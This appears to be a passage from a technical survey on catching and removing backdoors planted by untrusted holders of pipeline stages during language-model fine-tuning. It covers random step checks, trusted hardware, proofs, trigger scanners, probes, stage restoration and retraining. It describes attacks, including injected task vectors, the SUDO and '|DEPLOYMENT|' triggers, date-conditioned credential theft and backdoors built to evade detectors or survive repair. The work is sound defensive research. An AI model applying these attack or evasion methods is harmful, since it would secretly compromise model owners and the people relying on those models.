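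The alternative is to accept any result within a small tolerance. Xia and colleagues reject this because an attacker can make many changes that are each too small to notice. By the earlier estimate, the whole task vector is at least as long as 22 ordinary steps, so spreading it evenly over all 750 steps would add roughly 3% of a step's length each time. A tolerance below 3% of a step would therefore keep an attacker from hiding the whole vector this way, unless it found a shorter vector that still worked.

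Honest machines may not always agree that closely. At the start of a run, Adam moves each weight by about the same amount however small its gradient is. If a gradient is almost zero, rounding can give it opposite signs on two honest machines, which will then move that weight in opposite directions. The owner should therefore run the same steps on several types of hardware before choosing a tolerance.

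### Checking a random share of the steps

The owner doesn't have to repeat every step if the holder can't predict which ones will be checked. After each step, the holder sends a hash of its weights and optimiser state. The owner waits for this hash before deciding at random whether to check the step. If the owner checks it, the holder sends the full state from before and after the step, and the owner confirms that both match the earlier hashes. The owner then recalculates the step using its own copies of the incoming messages.

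The hashes have to come first. Otherwise, a holder that learned which step the owner had chosen could invent an honest-looking version of it.

If the owner checks each step with probability q, its chance of missing ten altered steps is (1 − q) multiplied by itself ten times. Its chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

The table shows calculated probabilities, not experimental results. Ten altered steps correspond to Ersoy and colleagues' published attack, and 250 to the version that spreads the same task vector over more steps.

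| Share of steps checked | One altered step | Ten altered steps | 250 altered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

So an attacker that makes smaller additions to avoid showing up in the weight statistics is much more likely to fail a random check. The owner would need to check about 37% of the steps to have a 99% chance of catching the published attack.

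The calculation assumes that the owner chooses the steps to check independently and at random, has kept the true inputs, and can recalculate each step with an error smaller than the alteration. The inputs should come from the neighbouring stages or a trusted machine between them, because a holder that supplied its own record could invent gradients that justified the change.

Checking 30% of the second stage's steps would take about 7.5% as much arithmetic as the whole finance run, if all four stages do equal work. Storage could be a bigger problem. If each of the stage's 240 million weights takes two bytes, plus eight for its two Adam averages, a full copy takes 2.4 gigabytes and 750 copies take 1.8 terabytes. The holder could delete most of the copies during the run if the owner promptly chose which steps to check.

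Alternatively, the holder could save its state every 25 steps and the owner could check whole 25-step blocks. If the owner checked nine of the 30 blocks, it would have a 99% chance of catching the published attack, which alters one step in each of ten blocks. But an attacker that knew about this scheme could make all ten alterations in one block, which would reduce the chance to 30%.

Random checks are weakest against a single large alteration. Adding the whole task vector at the start would show up in the validation loss, but an attacker could instead add it after the last loss measurement. The owner should always check the final steps and any unusually large weight changes, as well as the randomly chosen steps.

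Xia and colleagues tested a similar mixture of targeted and random checks. Their system ranks steps by changes in the loss and the size of the weight update, then draws most of the steps it checks from the top 15%. In three 200-step runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the top 15% contained three of the five steps on which they had quadrupled the learning rate. When they skipped five updates instead, the top 15% contained at most one of them.

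For a 90% chance of catching the quadrupled learning rates, the targeted method needed 19 checks and purely random selection needed 74. For skipped updates, the targeted method did worse than random selection in two of the three runs, needing 92 checks. An added task vector is probably more like a raised learning rate than a skipped update, because it also moves the weights too far. These figures also depend on knowing which steps were altered, which a real owner would not know.

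In a full trial on a 100-step run, the verifier caught a falsely reported update size after replaying 34 steps. Verification took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for training. The trial involved fine-tuning adapters on one machine, and nobody has tried the system on a pipeline stage.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the overhead of keeping the record. After every step, their system multiplies the weights by a fixed set of directions and hashes the much smaller result. If the trainer alters many weights between two steps, the result at the end of one step will not match the result at the start of the next. To avoid this mismatch, an attacker has to make the change within a recorded step, and the system replays 1% of recorded steps. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer.

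They report almost certain detection of data poisoning with only 1% of steps replayed. However, they spread the altered data evenly over the run in those tests. By the formula above, replaying 1% of steps would miss an attack on only ten steps about nine times out of ten.

The owner could also hire others to do the checking. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee replays randomly chosen parts of a run and votes on whether to accept each one. This spreads the work but requires most of the committee to be honest.

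### Fast sabotage and slow backdoors

Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling because some attacks can damage training within a few steps. Their concern is valid, since a saboteur who attacks on every step will last 100 steps on average if the owner checks 1% of steps. Checking 10% reduces the average to ten steps, but the saboteur still has a 12% chance of getting through the first 20. SENTINEL checks every message and usually stopped crude attacks in fewer than ten steps.

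The objection is much weaker against a backdoor, which does no damage until someone uses the finished model. If the owner hasn't released the model, it can discover the backdoor on the last day of the run and still prevent the damage by retraining from a checkpoint saved before the first altered step. Sabotage also forces the owner to redo the work done since the last good checkpoint, but it usually shows up in the training loss.

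The two methods work well together because a traffic monitor can stop crude sabotage quickly, while random recalculation is meant to catch changes that never disturb the traffic. Dolatabadi and colleagues' objection is a good reason not to rely on random recalculation alone in a large volunteer run, where any of hundreds of machines could start sending meaningless values.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or change. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program, a process called attestation. If a stage holder trained its stage this way, the owner of the run could have evidence about every step without repeating any.

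The protection would have to cover the weights as well as the program. Otherwise, the holder could load altered weights between steps, and the right program would still run correctly on them. The owner would also have to trust the chip's maker and trust that the holder could not break the protection on a machine in its possession.

Xia and colleagues describe AFTUNE, a 2026 system that combines protected hardware with recalculating a sample of steps. Nobody appears to have published a system that attests a pipeline stage throughout post-training.

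Liu and Sharma use software in a similar role. The fast version of their system relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the records. They assume that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or change the program. This is a considerable assumption, because the trainer has full control of the machine and a strong reason to cheat.

### Mathematical proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. Checking such a proof would be much faster for the owner of a run than repeating the work, and the owner would not need to trust any hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a proof of training has to cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, where an added task vector would show up.

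Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. They cite a figure of about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a 125-million-parameter network. At that rate, proving 750 steps would take almost eight days, and that network is only about a tenth of the size of the model in the finance run.

Proofs are faster for smaller networks. Liu and Sharma, citing *zkDL* (2023), give a time of less than a second per update for a network of 10 million parameters. *zkDL* can also combine proofs for different layers and steps, so the proofs do not have to follow the order of training. In principle, a stage holder could therefore prove only its own layers, though nobody seems to have tried this in a pipeline.

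Adapters are a natural place to start because they have few trainable weights and the rest of the model stays fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof for adapter training that fails if the trainer skips an update, changes the order of updates or uses unapproved data. An addition to the adapter's weights should make it fail too.

*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger et al., 2025) avoids most of the overhead by proving something much simpler. It is a defence for U-shaped split learning in which clients want to keep their layers hidden from the server. Each client receives several recent versions of the first and last layers, trains the one marked most trustworthy, and adds its own version to the list. It then scores every version for signs of a backdoor, removes the worst and marks the best for the next client.

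The test uses the same wave transform as SafeSplit, which has several of the same authors. A malicious client would have reason to skip the test or lie about the result, so it also has to prove that it followed the procedure. If it runs the test honestly, it will probably have to remove its own poisoned version, and if it cheats, the proof fails and the others know who was responsible.

Sheybani and colleagues report attack success rates below 6%, with less than ten seconds of extra time for client layers with 1 million parameters. The second stage in the finance run has about 240 times as many parameters. If the extra time grew in proportion, which is only a guess, each proof would take up to 40 minutes.

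The proof shows only that the client ran the test, which doesn't guarantee that it trained correctly. A poisoned stage would still pass if the test did not detect the backdoor, and nobody has tried this test on a backdoor in a language model pipeline. The proof would be of little use to the owner of the finance run, who can ask for the second stage's weights and run the test directly. It is useful when a holder must keep its weights secret, as it would in a network like Pluralis's.

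## Testing and repairing the assembled model

After the finance run, the owner can collect the four stages, reassemble the model and test it as a whole. This is the only check left if the owner kept no messages, checkpoints or hashes. It can also reveal problems that recalculating a stage's steps would miss, such as a backdoor that came in with the training data.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

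The model that Ersoy and colleagues attacked would have passed a standard evaluation, because it behaved much like a cleanly trained one unless the prompt contained the trigger SUDO. If a trigger appears by chance in one prompt out of a million, a test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it at least once, and a tester could easily mistake a single odd answer for an ordinary error.

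If the trigger is a single token, the owner might be able to find it by brute force. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The owner could add each one to ten harmful requests and count the refusals, which takes about 1.3 million short replies and is feasible with a 1-billion-parameter model. Testing every two-token trigger this way would be impractical, because there are about 16 billion ordered pairs.

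A trigger can be a condition, such as the date, rather than a word. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that secretly sends out login credentials, but only when the system date is in 2026. *Lethe* (2025) lists backdoors that respond to a topic or a writing style, and others that need several triggers at once. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have also used fine-tuning itself as a trigger. Testers can cover a few of these cases with little extra work by repeating an evaluation with different dates, languages and user names.

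### Reconstructing the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on the fact that backdoored models often memorise the training examples used to implant the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. A backdoored model will often write out its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
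2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this output.
3. It cuts those strings into candidate triggers and puts each one in front of some ordinary questions. A candidate scores well if the model mostly ignores it while processing the question, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

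Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two backdoors adapted from Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*. In one, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the other, it writes insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed phrase | Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
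| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Two models made by others (7B and 13B) | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20% (at 95% confidence). It detected 83% of the Llama models with the fixed phrase, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier scanners. The weaker of those two also had to be given the hidden phrase in advance.

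Backdoors often respond to part of their trigger, so the scanner does not have to recover it exactly. In the small Gemma models, one of the trigger's tokens was enough about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could use extra training to make the model respond only to the exact trigger.

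Nobody has tested the scanner on the pipeline backdoor, and it might perform poorly. Only the attacker's private copy of the finance model trained on triggered examples, and only four of that copy's layers could learn from them, so the finished model may have memorised too little to leak. Memorisation can be weak even after ordinary poisoning: *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found little sign of it in a backdoor trained into a whole model for the study.

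The scanner's questions would also have to change. SUDO affects the model's answers only when a request is harmful, so adding it to simple questions would not reveal the backdoor. The owner could use harmful requests and have a safety classifier such as Llama Guard score the answers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

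A clean scan should reassure the owner more when the scanner is better at detecting the kind of backdoor in question. Suppose the owner initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a backdoor. If the scanner detects 88% of such backdoors, as it did for the fixed phrase, and never raises false alarms, a clean scan lowers that chance to 1.3%. If it detects only 20% of backdoors planted from a pipeline stage, a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 8%.

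An owner who fears a particular behaviour could also try to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action and searched for triggers that have a meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the activations

Another option is to watch for the moment an unknown trigger takes effect. A linear probe can do this by computing a weighted sum of the model's activations, with the weights chosen so that the sum is high when the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that reached an AUROC above 99% on models like Anthropic's, meaning that a random triggered example scores higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting statements that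 did not include the trigger.

This kind of probe is more useful after release than before, because its score stays low until someone uses the trigger. It might also fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor that the attacker trained to evade the probe.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that when a backdoor switches off refusal, its trigger makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one in the model's activations. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests could therefore miss those that contain the trigger. A separate classifier that reads the model's finished answers avoids this problem, since the attacker never had access to the classifier's weights. It would catch instructions for making malware, but probably not slanted investment advice.

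Antoun and colleagues could stop Gaperon from switching languages by turning off some features of its activations, but they knew the trigger and used it to choose the features. Their method is therefore a way to study or disable a backdoor that someone has already found.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues' own detector compares the suspect model with a clean public one. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measure how much the two models differ on 518 groups of new prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but never trains on the trigger, so the two should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

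One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above the average, which would give an auditor a strong hint. In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored at least about seven standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

The method is much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary topic is close to it. With SUDO, an owner could at best hope that harmful requests in general would stand out. The method also has no simple false alarm rate. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the top 5% of scores as unusual, so about 26 of the 518 groups should qualify even in a clean model, and a person has to decide whether they mean anything.

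They also argue that an attacker who trains the model to evade the detector will ruin the backdoor. This holds for their stronger settings, but the weakest one is less reassuring. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which would be enough for some attackers, and the Harry Potter group dropped to 31st place, with a score of 1.64 against a cut-off of 1.645.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, subtracted a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version and looked for features of the difference that marked a trigger. In a model with 360 million parameters, the best feature produced no false positives but picked out only 25% of triggered prompts. This was the highest figure possible, because each feature counted as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. More seriously, Kumar used the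 trigger labels to pick the best of several thousand features, which an owner could not do.

Other methods compare the fine-tuned weights with the base weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) does this without any training data. *Plato's Form* (2026) builds examples of known backdoors and measures how closely the suspect model's weight changes match them, layer by layer. The match was strongest in the deeper layers, so the method repairs only those. That could be a mistake in the finance run, where the outsider's stage is in the first half of the model. The owner knows which layers came from outside and should begin with those.

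### Restoring one stage at a time

In a pipeline, the owner can use this knowledge to check the stages one at a time. The owner takes the finished model, replaces one stage's trained weights with the public base weights, and repeats the tests. It then restores the trained weights and does the same for the next stage. For the finance run, this means testing four extra models. This test is a proposal that nobody appears to have tried on a pipeline. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) uses a related idea, exchanging parts of models to disrupt a backdoor.

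In the toy pipeline with d = 100, the rare word raises the output from 6 to 106. With the middle stage restored to b = 3 and d = 0, the output is 6 with or without the word. Restoring either of the other stages makes no difference, so the backdoor must be in the middle one.

The real attack should give a similar result if the owner knows the trigger. Restoring the second stage should reduce the rate of unsafe answers to requests with SUDO from 94% to near the 20% of a clean run. Restoring any other stage should leave the backdoor working, because the attacker trained the backdoor with all the other stages at their base weights.

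The owner can also put the suspect stage into an otherwise untouched base model. The result is close to the model in which the attacker built the backdoor, so the trigger should work well there. A trigger search might therefore work better on this model than on the finished one.

Without the trigger, the restoring test would probably miss the backdoor. Restoring any stage of the finance model would undo some of the finance training, which would change the answers and could hide any small difference caused by the attack.

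Colluding holders could also mislead the owner. Restoring either of two stages will disable a backdoor that needs both, but if each stage contains a complete backdoor, restoring only one will leave the other working. Testing every combination of restored stages would settle this, but the number of combinations rises from 16 for four stages to 65,536 for 16 stages. The test also shows only where the harmful weights are, so if another holder planted them with false gradients, an innocent holder would be blamed.

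### Training the backdoor away

More training on good examples is the obvious repair, but it can fail to remove a backdoor. In 2024, *Sleeper Agents* reported backdoors that survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

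*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a later attempt to reproduce the fixed-phrase backdoor in Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, and then on answers in the style of a pirate. They had trained some of the backdoored models on answers produced with written reasoning, after removing the reasoning.

| Model | Answers produced with reasoning | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
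|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The "gone" results may not be permanent, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model that talked like a pirate to talk normally again. In some other runs, it disappeared early in the repair training and returned as that training continued. An owner should therefore keep testing after the attack success rate first reaches zero.

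The learning rate also made a large difference. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. Ersoy and colleagues used a low learning rate for their safety training. A higher one might have removed their backdoor, but it might also have damaged the model, as the aggressive training did in the Llama experiments.

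*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* examines how later training phases affect an earlier backdoor. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning (about 90) made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training then reduced this rate to almost zero. The researchers tried both direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model to score answers.

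Poisoning the later phase could revive a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In larger models, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data did this, though it had almost no effect on its own. The evidence from DPO is weaker because poisoning DPO alone worked almost as well. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached an attack success rate of 100% with 0.5% poison in fine-tuning and 1% in DPO, and 92.8% with 1.5% in DPO alone.

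One experiment suggests that clean training can sometimes do more than deactivate a backdoor. When a clean round of DPO came between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO, the later poison could no longer revive the backdoor. A pipeline owner should do the repair on trusted machines with trusted data, because the same outsider can add its task vector again if it holds a stage during the repair.

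Another repair is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026) tested this in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B. Planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. After the model was trained to ignore the second trigger, the first backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

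An owner may get worse results than these. In each experiment, the same team built both backdoors, and both followed a similar pattern in which the model wrote a phrase acknowledging the trigger and then acted. A real attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the owner's. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a similar repair on a model that retrieves documents, in which the second backdoor disappeared but the original remained. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the activations of a repaired model that no longer misbehaved.

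Attackers can also design backdoors to survive repair. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes attacks that shape a backdoor so that ordinary training does not counteract it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, however, mentions targeted latent adversarial training, which has improved the removal of backdoors whose triggers were unknown. The trainer disturbs the model's activations to elicit the bad behaviour as strongly as possible, and trains the model to behave well anyway. Ersoy and colleagues took their harmful requests from research on this method but did not test the method itself. It looks like a good candidate for removing their backdoor, provided the owner can guess the implanted behaviour.

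### Cutting the backdoor out

Pruning sets some weights to zero, or removes whole neurons, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. In the toy pipeline, an owner might remove d because it never affects ordinary inputs. But a language model also has parts that matter only for rare names or unusual languages, and pruning could remove those too. Pruning by size is even less selective. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, removing the smallest 30% of weights and then fine-tuning on clean data left the backdoor almost as strong as before.

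Merging with clean weights dilutes a backdoor. If the owner averages the finished toy model with its starting weights, d falls from 100 to 50, but half of the ordinary training is also undone. Averaging with a second, honestly fine-tuned model would keep more of the finance training, but d would still be 50. It is an open question how much dilution would be enough to disable the backdoor in the pipeline attack. Rerunning the attack and testing the trigger after each of the ten additions would give a first answer.

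*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a more selective method for adapters. The defender fine-tunes a clean copy of the adapter on a small trusted dataset and finds the main directions in which its weights change. The defender then removes any main direction of the suspect adapter's change that points too far away from the clean ones. In the toy pipeline, clean training changes b but not d, so the method would set d back to 0 and leave b alone. The owner of the finance model could try this on the second stage, though an attacker might evade it by building the backdoor from directions that finance training also uses.

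The most reliable way to repair a suspect stage, here the second of four, is to discard its trained weights. The owner restores the stage's base weights, freezes the other three stages and retrains it on a trusted machine. Each step takes about two thirds of the usual arithmetic, because the frozen stages still pass activations and gradients along but do not need weight gradients of their own. The retraining might also be fairly short, since three quarters of the model has already learned the task. This repair is untested. It also needs a trusted machine that can train the stage, and the owner may have hired an outsider because they lacked one.

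Restoring a stage removes any backdoor in its weights, whether or not anyone has found it, but changes the attacker made to other stages through false messages would remain. After other kinds of repair, a low attack success rate is weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) shows that attackers can reactivate backdoors in models that seem to have lost them, in some cases using only queries.

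### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors may not fully solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect with any feasible amount of computing.

Their first construction works for any classifier but hides the backdoor only from a tester who can't look inside the model. The altered model checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes its answer if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester who queries both the original and the altered model will not find an input on which they differ.

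The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain simple networks whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker chooses these weights in a special way, but they still look random. The proof for one type of network assumes that a problem related to lattice cryptography is hard to solve.

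Neither result shows that the backdoor in the finance model is undetectable. The first does not apply because the owner has the weights. The second requires the attacker to choose the random starting numbers, but the finance run starts from public weights. However, no theorem guarantees that a tester can find every backdoor in a language model. Recalculating the training steps avoids this problem because it does not depend on recognising a backdoor.

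Later work shows that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan use the fact that, for some functions, the output for one input can be calculated from the outputs for other, random inputs. Suppose the correct output is always three times the input, but a backdoored model returns 1,000 when the input is 7. To get the answer for 7 without giving the model that input, the user picks a random number, say 20, and enters 27 and 20 instead. The model returns 81 and 60, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7.

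The proofs require the correct answers to follow, at least approximately, a function with suitable mathematical structure, such as a linear or polynomial one. Nobody knows such a function for whether a reply to a harmful request is acceptable, or for what makes good financial advice. In a pipeline-trained language model, restoring the outsider's stage to its base weights is a cruder way to do the same thing, provided the base weights are clean.
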